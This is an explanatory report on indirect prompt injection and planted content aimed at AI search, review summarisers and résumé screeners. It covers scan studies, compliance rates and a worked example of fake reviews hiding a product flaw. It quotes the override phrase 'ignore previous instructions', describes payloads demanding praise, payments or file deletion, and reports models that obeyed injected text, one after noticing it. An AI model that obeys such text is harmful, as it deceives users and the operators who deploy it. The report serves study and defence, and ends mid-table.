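# Manipulating AI search, review summaries and hiring screens with adversarial content

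## How AI systems read other people's text

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text in response. Companies now use LLMs to summarise web pages and customer reviews, recommend products, rank job applicants and check advertisements. All of these tasks rely on text written by other people, often people with a stake in the result, such as the seller who wrote a product page or the applicant who wrote a résumé. Adversarial content is text written to bias the model's output, either through instructions that human readers cannot see or through false statements that look like ordinary writing.

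The most familiar case is AI search, in which a service retrieves web pages and has an LLM write one answer from them. Some research papers call such a service a "generative engine". A conventional search engine returns a list of links, and the user opens a few and weighs them up. In AI search the model does much of that weighing, and the user may never open the pages.

### From a question to an answer

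In this invented example, a small company sells a travel kettle called the Ostrel. The product page has a description, a table of specifications and customer reviews, several of which complain that the lid leaks. Someone asks an AI search service which travel kettle to buy.

The service first turns the question into search queries. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) listed the parts of Microsoft's Bing Chat, an early AI search service: query generation from the user's conversation, a connection to the search engine, answer generation and citations. Microsoft had not published the full details, and other services may work differently. An outsider usually has little control over the queries. The kettle company cannot choose what people ask, though it can guess the likely wording and write its page around it. An outsider can have more influence when the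 conversation already contains manipulated text. In the Greshake tests, Bing Chat sometimes ran further searches to find support for an instruction that an outsider had slipped in.

The next step is retrieval, where the search engine picks the pages that the model will see. A page that ranks too low never reaches the model, so its text has no effect. Outsiders can influence this step in many ways. The company can tune its page to rank higher, which is ordinary search engine optimisation (SEO), or get other sites to link to it. It can also write on pages it does not own. Anyone with an account can post user-generated content (UGC), such as forum posts, comments and self-published articles, and a forum thread about kettles may well rank above the kettle company's own site.

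The service then converts each page into something the model can take in. What a web server sends is a mixture of visible text, layout tags, styling rules, comments for programmers and descriptive metadata, with technical headers in front. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, worked with four common forms of input:

- plain text, with all the markup stripped out
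- the HTML, with tags, scripts and comments left in
- the raw response, which includes the server's headers
- a snapshot of the page as a browser renders it, with some cues about what is visible

The format in which a model receives a web page can affect whether it follows hidden instructions. White text on a white background is invisible in a browser, but once the styling is stripped out, it looks like any other text on the page. HTML at least preserves the rule that made the text white. In trials by Khodayari and colleagues, models followed injected instructions most often when they received the page as plain text, which the researchers attributed to the missing cues. Some of the gap arose because HTML and raw responses are long, and several models failed on them before producing anything usable. Someone who posts a review controls only its words, while the page's owner controls every layer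 of the page.

The service now assembles the model's input, or prompt, by joining the operator's instructions, the user's question and the text of the retrieved pages into one long document. The kettle company cannot delete the operator's instructions or a rival's page, but it can put any text on its own page, including text that imitates the operator's instructions.

Finally, the model writes the answer and the service attaches citations. Outsiders don't touch this step directly, but it is the only one the user sees. If the answer recommends the Ostrel and omits the leaking lid, the user can't easily tell whether the retrieved pages lacked the complaints or something on a page caused the model to drop them. Citations are of limited help. Greshake and colleagues instructed Bing Chat to avoid *The New York Times* and then asked it for the day's US headlines. The newspaper appeared among the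 links but not in the summary.

### Documents that go straight to the model

A résumé screener reads the file an applicant submits, with no retrieval step. The employer's software converts the file to text, and a model scores it against the job's requirements. An advertisement checker, which decides whether an advertisement may run, likewise has to read what the advertiser supplies. Neither the applicant nor the advertiser has to rank in search results first, so trying to manipulate these systems takes almost no effort.

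A search answer draws on several pages, so a false claim on one may be corrected by another. An AI screener may have only the applicant's own account. It also gives a score or an approval, which leaves less room for qualification than a paragraph does, so a single sentence in the application can change the outcome.

Review summaries fall in between. The shop's software passes the reviews to the model, so they don't have to compete for ranking, but many people wrote them, including real customers and possibly competitors.

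### One stream of text

A human recruiter who found a line in a résumé ordering its approval would recognise that the applicant wrote it and probably reject the application, but a model can't reliably do the same.

The usual explanation starts with how an LLM splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one from everything before it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the model therefore makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data. Developers put both into one prompt and then treat the response as if the model had kept them strictly separate.

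Older systems had a related problem and mostly solved it. In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier (2024) compares prompt injection to a weakness in early telephone networks, which carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a whistle could work as a command. The phone companies fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s. Databases had SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form that expects, say, a name. Programmers can now send the command and the name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command. David C argues that LLMs have no equivalent separate place for data, and that complete mitigation may never come.

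Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turned the argument into a proof. An LLM converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and uses the same conversion for everybody's text. The word "should" gets the same vector in the operator's instructions as in a kettle review. Now imagine an ideal detector that looks at one vector and must decide whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, with even odds beforehand. Its lowest possible error rate is

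P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two sources produce vectors with identical frequencies to 1 when they have no vectors in common. At a TV of 0.9 the detector still gets 5% of cases wrong. The error falls to zero only if the two sources never overlap, and a shared vocabulary guarantees that they do. The rest of the proof adds two things. The model's later layers blend information from all parts of the input, so a stranger's text enters the computation behind the model's decisions. And no finite amount of training can check every way of encoding the same content.

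This result is narrower than it may sound. Pant and colleagues assume the overlap, rather than derive it, in a model's deeper layers, where the model can use context as well as single words. They rule out only a perfect guarantee, so attacks may still succeed only rarely. Their theorem covers particular decisions, such as whether to refuse a request, use a tool or write to memory, but not a preference between two products. It also doesn't apply to designs that enforce separation through separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, hard limits on which parts of the input can influence which, or an outside program that authorises actions. An outside program can stop a model from sending an email, but it is harder to see how one would stop a model from writing a flattering summary, because writing the summary is the permitted action.

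Developers mark off outside text with delimiters, label it as untrusted and warn the model about it. These measures are useful but do not create a hard security boundary, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026).

### Commands and false material

The text discussed so far works as a command. In indirect prompt injection, somebody places such text in material that an LLM will read, so that the model follows that person instead of its user or operator. The command is called a hidden instruction when human readers of the page or document cannot see it. On the Ostrel page, this might be an invisible line directing the model to rank the kettle first and leave out the leaks.

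The other method gives the model false material instead of instructions and relies on the model to process it as usual. Hidden keywords (some papers say "data injection") are invisible text that adds false or repeated facts, such as an award the kettle never won or a skill the applicant does not have. Planted content is visible, ordinary-looking text that someone publishes so that AI search will retrieve and repeat it. The kettle company might write a "best travel kettles" article under another name, put the Ostrel at the top and post it on a site that ranks well.

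The two methods fail for different reasons. A hidden instruction fails if the model ignores commands in retrieved text, or if the conversion step discards text that a browser would not display. Neither defense stops planted content, because it contains no command and hides nothing. Planted content fails if it isn't retrieved or if the other pages outweigh it. The security property that Pant and colleagues define explicitly allows a model's decisions to depend on the meaning of outside text. A model that reads a fake article correctly and recommends the Ostrel because of it has therefore not violated the property.

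### Who writes it, and what they gain

Site owners have the most control, and they account for most of the injected instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web. Some are trying to sell something, but many want to stop automated scrapers from reusing their text, or to make a bot reveal itself by including a particular word in its reply. The presence of an instruction aimed at an LLM is therefore poor evidence of commercial manipulation unless its content is also known.

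Sellers want AI systems to recommend their products or leave complaints out of review summaries, and job applicants want an interview. Advertisers of fraudulent products want an AI checker to approve ads it should reject. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page with hidden text apparently written for that purpose. Unit 42 also found a case of SEO poisoning, which means pushing a deceptive or malicious page up search results or into AI recommendations. The page promoted a phishing site that impersonated a betting platform. Unit 42 rates hiring and review manipulation as medium severity, and scam approvals and SEO poisoning as high. It based these ratings on the attacker's intent because it had limited information about which techniques worked.

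Competitors, who gain when a rival's product looks bad, cannot edit the Ostrel page, but they can post reviews and forum comments or publish a comparison in which the kettle does badly. Agencies do this sort of work for clients. Their trade is called generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means shaping web content so that AI search mentions or favours it. GEO can be honest, as when a company corrects its specifications and answers common questions clearly, but it also includes paying for fake comparison articles.

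### Hidden text before and after LLMs

Site owners have hidden text from readers to influence search engines for nearly as long as web search has existed. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the 1998 paper that presented Google, Brin and Page complained that people abused any text not shown to users, and that numerous companies specialised in manipulating search engines for profit. In the classic version, a site owner repeated popular search terms in white text on a white background, and engines that matched keywords ranked the page higher. Google made this less rewarding by also using PageRank, a score that hidden words on a page don't raise because it is based on the links pointing to the page. Links from high-scoring pages count for more.

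People kept trying to raise their search rankings with hidden text. Cutts, a Google engineer who worked on web spam, mocks a picture-frame shop in his undated post *SEO Mistakes* for listing phrases about wedding centrepieces and Christmas gifts in very pale grey, sorted by length. By 2023 Google said it ignored such text and that no site would outrank another because of it, as Search Engine Roundtable reported in *Google: We Ignore Hidden Text On A Page* (2023). Google's statement covers ranking, but not what an LLM does with the same words once the page is in its prompt.

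Hidden text could influence a ranking formula only through keywords, but a model that follows written instructions gives people a reason to hide whole sentences. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and early discussion assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues dropped that assumption in February 2023 and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for instructions that reach the model through retrieved material. They tested it on Bing Chat, code-completion software and applications they had built themselves. Bing Chat gave wrong summaries, denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize and produced undisclosed advertising, a use they labelled "Prompts as SEO". The prompts often worked on the first attempt, even when they contained spelling mistakes.

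The researchers demonstrated these attacks but gave no success rates. For ethical reasons they put nothing on the public web. They opened local files in Microsoft's browser and let the Bing Chat sidebar read them, so they tested how the chatbot handled a page but not whether a search would retrieve it. Press reports could obscure this. Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing's AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say* described text in zero-size type and gave the example of a compromised Wikipedia page about Einstein, but the researchers had run the Wikipedia scenario only as a mock-up in their own application. They also anticipated the second method, warning that malicious actors could flood the internet with disinformation to dominate chatbots' summaries.

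White-on-white text has since reappeared in places where search ranking doesn't matter, including a US court filing that Walsh (2026) discusses in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*. On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that it counts attempts to manipulate its AI-generated answers as spam, alongside attempts to manipulate rankings, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). Google wrote no new rules and applied its existing ones, including the ban on hidden text, to AI answers.

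## Hidden instructions on web pages: how many there are and whether models obey

Researchers have found instructions aimed at LLMs on about eight in every million public web pages. Few of these instructions promote anything, and models usually ignore them. This evidence comes mainly from Khodayari and colleagues. Google and Unit 42 also looked for such instructions, but neither published totals.

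### How the largest scan worked

Khodayari and colleagues processed about half of the October 2025 collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. This gave them 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts. A host is roughly one website and can hold thousands of pages.

Running a detection model over that much text would have cost too much, so they searched for phrases. They collected known wordings, such as "ignore previous instructions", from research papers and security reports, then swapped in alternatives (e.g. "commands" for "instructions") until they had 3,963 distinct phrases.

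A page that contains one of these phrases may only be discussing prompt injection, as tutorials, news stories and code samples do. The researchers therefore grouped matches with the same wording and position, opened representative pages in a browser, and checked the unresolved matches individually. They kept a match only if it worked as an instruction to a machine, except in HTTP headers, the lines that a server sends ahead of a page and that browsers don't display. They accepted every match there because such phrases have no ordinary reason to be in a header.

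Of 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, 12,075 survived, or 43%. They were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, so the rate is

9,676 ÷ 1,200,000,000 ≈ 8 pages per million

Counted by host, the rate is about 11 per million. If an AI search service picked ten pages at random from the archive for each answer, roughly one answer in 12,000 would draw on a page with an injected instruction. Real services don't pick at random, so this only gives a sense of scale. The rate was lower among the 10,000 most popular sites and rose sharply among those ranked below 100,000, so injected instructions should be even rarer in well-ranked search results. Job listings, shopping and web hosting were exceptions, with higher rates even on some popular sites.

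The study's headline total of 15,387 injections is larger because it includes results from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet addresses and index the servers that respond. The researchers searched these services only for responses containing the phrases, so the results can't give a rate. But the study's figures on purpose and placement cover the combined set, which spans 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts.

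Even the combined total overstates how many people do this. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections into 363 templates, or groups of near-identical wording, and 54 of these account for 95% of all cases. The most common template tells the model to return random numbers and appears 3,504 times on 373 hosts. Some other templates each come from a single site that repeats the same line on hundreds of pages. Five of the ten most widespread templates account for 4,274 injections, more than a quarter of all those found, but appear on six hosts at most. The number of hosts is therefore a better guide to how many people are involved. Shared wording could come from a shared tool or from people copying a line from a blog post, and the researchers found no sign of coordination.

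### What the instructions ask for

Only 1,521 of the 15,387 injections, about a tenth, try to improve somebody's reputation or visibility. Khodayari and colleagues call this reputation manipulation and divide it further:

- 1,040 promote a product or other content, on 35 hosts
- 542 demand that the model cite the page, on 2 hosts
- 502 demand a positive review, on 85 hosts
- 346 try to get a link into the output, on 10 hosts
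- 48 promote a job candidate, on 23 hosts

These add up to 2,478 because one injection can have several labels. An invisible line on the Ostrel page that praised the kettle and told the model to cite the page would get the first two labels.

The share of one tenth could be too high or too low. Nearly all the forced citations seem to come from one site, where 541 copies of a template present the page as the authoritative source on its topic and instruct the model to trust no other. Without that site, the reputation manipulation category would shrink by about a third. Another site has 1,262 copies of a template that instructs the model to send the user to a particular domain instead. That is more than all the labelled promotions together, so the researchers must have put at least some of these copies in other categories. Counting all of them as reputation manipulation would raise the share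 to at most 18%. Regardless of the share, the researchers found reputation manipulation on only 139 hosts.

Many more injections (8,894) are meant to disrupt the model's work, nearly all with requests for garbage such as random numbers or endless repetition. Another 4,093 are objections to the reuse of personal information or copyrighted work, and 3,096 are meant to expose bots. A further 2,632 tell the model to drop its task for no clear purpose. Only 13 are attempts to steal data.

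Some hidden prompts are meant to detect bots. One job advertisement tells any AI assistant writing an application to begin with a specific phrase, so that the employer can spot AI-written applications. Other prompts are honeypots, which ask an automated visitor to request a particular web address and so leave a record of its visit.

Khodayari and colleagues class requests for garbage output as offensive and copyright notices as defensive, but the same person may well write both. Site owners who want to spoil a scraper's data have much the same grievance as those who ask it to stay away. One of the paper's examples contains a request for random numbers, followed by terms for anyone who trains a model on the site.

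They also report that 99% of the injections are orders for the model to abandon its current task. This figure may partly reflect the search method, because many of the search phrases were themselves orders to abandon a task. A polite request to mention the Ostrel first would probably not have matched any of them.

### Where the instructions are and how long they last

About half of the injections (7,887) are in HTTP headers. An AI search service that gives its model only the text or HTML of a page doesn't pass the headers on, so these injections can affect only systems that feed the model the whole server response.

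Most of the rest are in the page itself. Some are in places browsers don't display: comments left for programmers, metadata, and structured data (a machine-readable description that search engines use). Including those in headers, 70% of all injections are in places readers can't see without inspecting the code.

The remaining 4,608 are in ordinary page elements, where styling determines whether a reader can see them. The researchers loaded these pages in a browser in January 2026 and found 2,703 injections hidden and 236 visible. Most of the others had disappeared since the crawl.

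Site operators wrote 81% of the injections found through Common Crawl, and people whose job advertisements or other listings appear on someone else's platform wrote 18%. Ordinary users wrote only 220, in comments and forum posts on 81 hosts. User-generated content gives outsiders an easy way to put text on a well-ranked page, but few seem to use it for explicit commands, at least on sites Common Crawl can read.

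Many of the instructions are old. The researchers looked up earlier versions of the affected Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages. Among pages with a saved copy, 93% already had an injection three months before the crawl, 77% six months before and 66% a year before. Looking back from one date favours long-lived injections because it misses any that came and went between crawls. The injections look less stable when followed forward from the crawl. By January, about a third of those in ordinary page elements had gone, often because a listing had closed or a form had changed.

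### How often models obey

To test whether these instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues randomly selected 100 different prompts, each with a page that contained it. They gave every page to 13 models in four formats, asked for a summary each time, and read all 5,200 outputs. The models followed the injected instruction instead of the request for a summary in 81 runs, an overall compliance rate of 1.6%.

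The format made a large difference. The last column below leaves out the runs that failed.

| Page format | Compliance rate | Runs that failed | Compliance among completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Browser snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

The researchers' explanation is that converting a page to plain text removes the signs that a sentence was hidden. This is plausible, but the formats also differ in length. An instruction in a very long HTML file is a tiny part of what the model reads, and that alone might weaken its effect.

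The 3.9% compliance rate for plain text may understate how often models obey the prompts they receive, because some prompts may never have reached the model. Stripping a page down to its text usually removes comments and metadata along with the tags, including any prompts placed there.

The failed runs make the longer formats look safer than they are. A run failed when the page exceeded the model's context window, the limit on how much text it can take in, and each failure was counted as non-compliance. Excluding these runs raises the HTML compliance rate only from 1.1% to 1.4%, so plain text is still clearly the worst format. This correction is probably too small, because small models were the most likely both to fail and to obey. Developers whose models can't handle full HTML will also often strip pages to plain text, the format in which models comply most.

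Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, complied in 4.2% of runs. The rate was 0.6% for medium models, 1.2% for large ones and 0.6% for the two closed-source models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini. Medium models complied in only 12 runs and large ones in 14, too few to show that large models comply more often. On plain text alone, small models complied in 8.0% of runs, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups.

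The two closed-source models mentioned the injection in 25% of runs, and the small models did so in 5%. In six runs, a model identified the injected instruction but followed it anyway, in one case by switching to German.

The 3.9% figure covers 100 prompts with demands of every kind, including some that no summariser could carry out, such as deleting a database, so it should not be read as the chance that a hidden advertisement works. The researchers also counted each distinct prompt once, however many pages carried it. The prompts were ones people happened to write, mostly crude and probably untested.

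Instructions written for the purpose can succeed much more often. In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) built 141 test pages, each with a hidden instruction, and asked two models to summarise them. They scored 140 of the pages by hand and judged that the instruction had affected Llama 4 Scout's summary on 41 (29%) and Gemma 9B's on 22 (16%). All the successes came from four of the eight hiding places they tried: metadata, comments, transparent text and hidden scripts.

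These models received the HTML as well as the visible text, so access to markup that shows an instruction is hidden does not guarantee that a model will ignore it. The gap between 29% and the 1.1% that Khodayari and colleagues measured for HTML has several likely causes. The test pages were artificial, and only two models were tested. At least one of the instructions was also easy to follow while still summarising the page, since it asked for the summary in the voice of a pirate. A request to describe a kettle warmly may be just as easy to follow, and it is closer to what a seller wants than an order to print random numbers.

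Some models may be less likely to follow a hidden instruction when it includes a common injection phrase. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested instructions encoded in invisible characters, with and without the phrase "ignore all previous instructions". Adding the phrase reduced compliance from 32.0% to 23.9% in Claude Opus and from 11.8% to 6.1% in GPT-5.2, but raised it from 43.7% to 59.6% in Claude Sonnet. These rates don't carry over to web pages, because many of the trials gave the model help with decoding the characters. Still, scanners rely on this phrase to find injections, and it made injections less effective on two of the models tested, so the injections that are easiest to count may not be representative of the ones that would work.

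### Google's scan and Forcepoint's ten cases

Google's researchers also scanned Common Crawl, which the company says adds 2–3 billion pages a month, and published the results in April 2026 as *AI threats in the wild*. They searched for well-known phrases, used Google's Gemini model to judge whether each suspicious passage fitted the page around it, and then checked the results by hand. Like Khodayari and colleagues, they found that most matches were harmless text about prompt injection.

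In the remaining cases, some site owners were playing pranks, such as changing the tone of an assistant's reply. Others wanted AI summaries to add useful context, which Google regards as benign. Some tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Others tried to make assistants promote one business over others, and one used an elaborate prompt that Google thinks an automated SEO tool had generated. Google also found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, but most of these attempts looked like experiments by individual site owners. It saw little sign that anyone was using the more advanced attacks from published research.

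The figure usually quoted from this post is a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. It is hard to interpret because Google did not give the underlying counts, and a rise from 25 cases to 33 is the same percentage as a rise from 25,000 to 33,000. It is also unclear whether the figure includes commercial manipulation. Google's list of categories uses the word "malicious" only in the headings for data theft and destruction, and puts SEO under a separate heading. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, however, classed search manipulation as malicious when it summarised the findings. The figure is evidence that whatever Google counted as malicious increased over the three months, but not that sellers were responsible.

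A day before Google's post, the security company Forcepoint published ten cases from live websites. For *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani searched for four trigger phrases, including "If you are an LLM". Two of the ten cases involve promotion. One site uses nearly transparent text, one pixel high, to tell the model to direct users there and then stop. The text resembles the template that Khodayari and colleagues found 1,262 times on a single host. The other site has a hidden footer line asking any AI that summarises the page to credit the owner by name and steer readers towards the owner's consulting business. The line also asks the model to keep inserting the word "cows", which suggests that its author was at least partly joking.

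The remaining cases range from an attempted $5,000 payment to an order to delete files. Sewani concludes that attackers are actively using indirect prompt injection, but the evidence is the text on the pages, and none of the ten cases includes an AI system that obeyed it. The intent is also sometimes unclear. One page that supposedly tries to steal a secret key also tells the model not to reveal "the flag", a term for the hidden string that players hunt for in hacking competitions.

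Sewani thinks shared wording across several sites suggests organised tooling, but copying would explain it just as well. Help Net Security, which compared the two reports, noted that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

### Unit 42's telemetry

Unit 42 used telemetry, the data that its parent company's security products collect. It gives a low severity rating to nonsense output, anti-scraping messages and requests that waste computing time. As described earlier, a spa's page that asks only for praise is rated medium, and unauthorised payments are rated high. The critical rating is for destroying data, leaking confidential information or crashing systems.

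Unit 42 also identified 22 techniques, covering both how an author puts the prompt on the page and how they word it to try to get past a model's safeguards. Most cases (85.2%) rely on one kind of wording, which Unit 42 calls social engineering, such as claiming special authority or presenting the command as a routine check.

The most common aim in Unit 42's sample was irrelevant output, at 28.6%, which fits the other scans. The next two, data destruction at 14.2% and getting past AI content moderation at 9.5%, fit less well. Khodayari and colleagues found only 157 injections that try to run destructive or similar commands, about 1% of their total. Unit 42's sample probably leans towards malicious sites, because the products are designed to find them. But Unit 42 gives only percentages, so readers can't tell whether 9.5% means a handful of pages or thousands, or work out how common any of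 these aims is across the web. Its sample also overlaps with Forcepoint's, since both reports include the site that asks for $5,000.

The phishing site that impersonates a betting platform is the case closest to ordinary marketing. Its footer contains a visible line that describes it as the platform's official site in India and recommends it as the only trusted source. The line barely reads as a command, and a person who scrolled down would probably take it for clumsy advertising.

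### Why the two counts disagree about visibility

Unit 42 reports that 37.8% of the injections in its telemetry were visible plain text, the most common delivery method. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed only 236 visible injections out of 15,387, or 1.5%. Both figures can be right because the two teams counted different things.

HTTP headers explain much of the gap. They make up half of the academic set and are never visible on the page, whereas Unit 42's categories cover page content. Excluding headers, comments, metadata and structured data, 8% of the injections that the researchers could still find and check were visible. These were all in ordinary page elements.

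The definition of "hidden" probably explains much of the rest. Khodayari and colleagues counted text as hidden if it had too little contrast with its background, if another element covered it, or if it lay outside the viewport, the part of a page that is on screen. Their contrast threshold is 4.5 to 1, a standard from web accessibility guidelines, so pale grey text can fail it and still be legible. The viewport test may also have caught text that a reader could reach by scrolling. The positions of the 236 visible injections support this reading, since 69% were at the top left of the page and hardly any were in footers. Unit 42's betting-site line and another of its visible examples were both in footers, so Khodayari and colleagues might well have counted them as hidden.

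The search method also affects what each study finds. Visible text has to pass as normal writing, so whoever writes it has good reason to avoid phrases like "ignore all previous instructions". The betting-site line, for example, contains a claim to be trustworthy but no command to abandon anything, so a phrase search could easily miss it. The academic figure therefore covers commands in a fairly standard form, while Unit 42's sample also includes softer persuasion. A defence that removed all invisible text would remove most of the cases in the academic figure but leave over a third of those in Unit 42's sample.

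### What the scans miss

A website can recognise an AI agent by the name it announces and send it a different page from the one people see, a practice called cloaking. A scan of archived pages will miss it if the site sends the archive's crawler the ordinary page. In October 2026, Chen, Chen and Karray (*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, 2026) tested 4,705 popular sites for cloaking by requesting the same pages as an ordinary browser and under the names of various AI agents, then comparing the results.

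The researchers found only four sites that showed text written for AI systems to AI agents but not to browsers. On three of them, the text was harmless documentation. The fourth, a major news publisher, inserted a bank's sponsored copy into the pages it sent to AI agents, but not into those it sent to browsers or Google's search crawler. Of 77 sites whose pages contained phrases typical of text aimed at AI agents, 76 showed the same text to browsers. Cloaking therefore seems to hide little from the scans at present, at least on popular sites. The researchers could not rule out sites that cloak only for agents with a verified identity, because they could not impersonate such agents.

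Common Crawl's archive also misses sites that block its crawler. About 25% of the popular sites turned away a visitor using the crawler's name, but the share that block the real crawler may be lower, because sites also block impostors. When Chen and colleagues repeated some requests through Anthropic's real page-fetching service, it retrieved 77% of the pages that sites had refused to send to the researchers' imitation of it.

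Khodayari and colleagues' search phrases would also miss most injections in languages other than English, and Google describes its data as coming from the English-speaking web. Common Crawl skips pages that require a login, which excludes most of LinkedIn, Facebook and X. A text search also misses text inside images and commands in an unusual encoding. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound.

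Some sites give models instructions openly. About 17% of the domains that Chen and colleagues examined publish a file called llms.txt, which describes the site for language models. On roughly 70 sites, the file also includes directives meant to steer the model, which prescribe a description of the company, rank the site's own pages above outside sources or name a product to recommend. The researchers tested 66 of these directives on six models by asking questions that each directive might affect, with the directive kept in or removed. Keeping it raised the share of answers that followed it by 6.9 percentage points. When they warned the models that retrieved content was untrusted, the increase was still 6.7 points.

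This measure differs from a compliance rate, and the researchers chose questions on which the directives would matter. A service that never reads llms.txt would also be unaffected. Still, an open request related to the user's question had an effect, and a warning did almost nothing to reduce it. The injections that models mostly ignored in the summarising test were usually hidden orders to do something unrelated.

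The scans' largest omission is false content that contains no command. If the kettle company publishes an invented comparison test in which the Ostrel wins, a scanner has no phrase to search for and nothing to find in the page's code. Detecting the deception would require checking whether the test took place. None of the scans attempted this, so the figure of eight pages per million covers only explicit commands.

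## Keeping negative reviews out of AI summaries

Shops, map services and AI search use LLMs to condense customer reviews into a short paragraph. A seller can try to keep complaints out of that paragraph by hiding an instruction to the LLM, posting ordinary-looking fake reviews or withholding critical reviews. LLMs also leave out some complaints without any interference.

### How a review summary is made

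A popular product has more reviews than a shop wants to send to a model, so software usually selects some first. *End-to-End Aspect-Guided Review Summarization at Scale* (2025) describes a system for the shopping site Wayfair. The software extracts the themes each review mentions and the reviewer's opinion of each, then merges themes that mean the same thing. It keeps the five most frequent themes and picks representative reviews for each. The model then writes the summary from those reviews.

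Another system, described in *Improving User Experience with Personalized Review Ranking and Summarization* (2026), ranks reviews for each shopper and gives the model only those at the top. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) uses a method closer to AI search. It retrieves the reviews relevant to a shopper's question and has the model cite them. A map service also has to choose which reviews of a restaurant or hotel to give the model.

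The instructions for writing the summary can also limit criticism. *Flippi* (2025) describes a shopping assistant whose guidelines suggest up to three sentences on positive or neutral points, but only a brief mention of up to two negative ones. A summary of reviews for a kettle with five faults could therefore omit three of them, even if every review were genuine.

In *First Impressions* (2026), a user study of AI review summaries, negative summaries influenced shoppers more than positive ones. The researchers warn that overemphasizing one complaint could decide whether a shopper keeps considering a product, especially if the shopper doesn't also read individual reviews. Sellers therefore have a motive to remove criticism from summaries, and competitors have a motive to add it.

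### How fourteen fake reviews can hide a leak

Suppose the Ostrel kettle has 100 genuine reviews and the shop keeps the five most frequent themes, as in the Wayfair system. Twenty-five reviews mention the lid, and all 25 complain that it leaks. The company then posts 14 fake reviews that each praise the kettle's weight, price and cord without mentioning the lid.

| Theme | Genuine reviews that mention it | After adding 14 fake reviews |
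|---|---|---|
| Boiling speed | 40 | 40 |
| Appearance | 30 | 30 |
| Lid | 25 | 25 |
| Weight | 20 | 34 |
| Price | 18 | 32 |
| Cord | 12 | 26 |

The lid falls from third to sixth place among the themes, so the software no longer picks any reviews to represent it. The model's input will include the leak only if a review chosen for another theme mentions it. Yet the share of reviews that complain about the lid has barely changed, from 25% to 22%, and anyone who read through the reviews would soon find the problem.

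Denying the leak would work less well, because 14 fake reviews praising the lid would raise the number of reviews that mention it to 39. The lid would stay in the summary, probably as something buyers disagree about.

The result depends heavily on how the shop selects reviews. If the software drew ten at random, the chance that none mentioned the leak would be about 5% before the fakes and 7% after. Even 100 fake reviews would raise the chance only to 25%. But if the software took the ten reviews with the most "helpful" votes, a company that could push ten fakes to the top would control the model's entire input.

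Products with few genuine reviews are easier targets. With 20 reviews in the same proportions, about three fakes would push the lid out of the top five. In *Hijacking online reviews*, Fujisaki and Yang (2026) simulated star ratings in which users choose what to rate partly based on the current averages. They also found that a single malicious reviewer did the most damage when honest reviews were scarce.

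All this assumes that the fake reviews get past the shop's checks. LLMs have made convincing fakes easier to write. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) describes using a model to imitate the uneven length, tone and occasional mistakes of real reviews, and concludes that neither people nor machines could tell the results from genuine ones. Shops can also look at who posted a review and when. *Voluntary Servitude* (Zendel, Levy and colleagues, 2026) cites research on the review site Yelp in which reviewers' behaviour was a much better guide to suspect reviews than the wording of the reviews.

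A company that decides which reviews appear can get a favourable AI summary without using fake reviews. If it withholds the one-star reviews, even an accurate summary of the published ones will be favourable. In AI search, a critical page that ranks too low is likewise left out of the text the model summarises.

### Instructions to give only praise

In December 2024 the *Guardian* tested ChatGPT's search tool, then available to paying customers, on web pages with hidden text (Evershed, 2024, *ChatGPT search tool vulnerable to manipulation and deception, tests show*). One page imitated a review page for a camera. Without the hidden text, ChatGPT gave a favourable but balanced assessment. When the hidden text included an instruction to rate the product only positively, ChatGPT did so despite the negative ratings on the page, according to heise's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT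 Search*. The newspaper had made the page itself, so the test, like the earlier ones on Bing Chat, did not cover retrieval.

Unit 42 later documented a real attempt on the website of a spa in Costa Rica. The page contains zero-size text in the same colour as the background. The text tells an AI system to ignore its earlier guidelines, write a promotional review, leave out any negative or balanced evaluation, and make invented claims about the spa's advantages over its competitors. This demand resembles the 502 forced positive reviews that Khodayari and colleagues counted. Unit 42 does not report any AI system obeying the text. Customers usually complain on review sites and map services, so to hide those complaints, the instruction would also have to change how the model treated pages on those sites.

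Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* covers a wider range of AI products than the *Guardian* test. On 10 and 11 June 2026, its testers made a community review page for fictional wireless earbuds and gave each of twelve assistants its own copy at a secret address. The page contained a visible but unsupported claim that the battery stops holding a charge after about three months. It also contained an invisible instruction to call the earbuds the best available and add a unique tag to the reply. The testers asked each assistant about the earbuds and whether there was anything they should know before buying. They then checked server logs to see which assistants had fetched the page.

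| What happened | Assistants |
|---|---|
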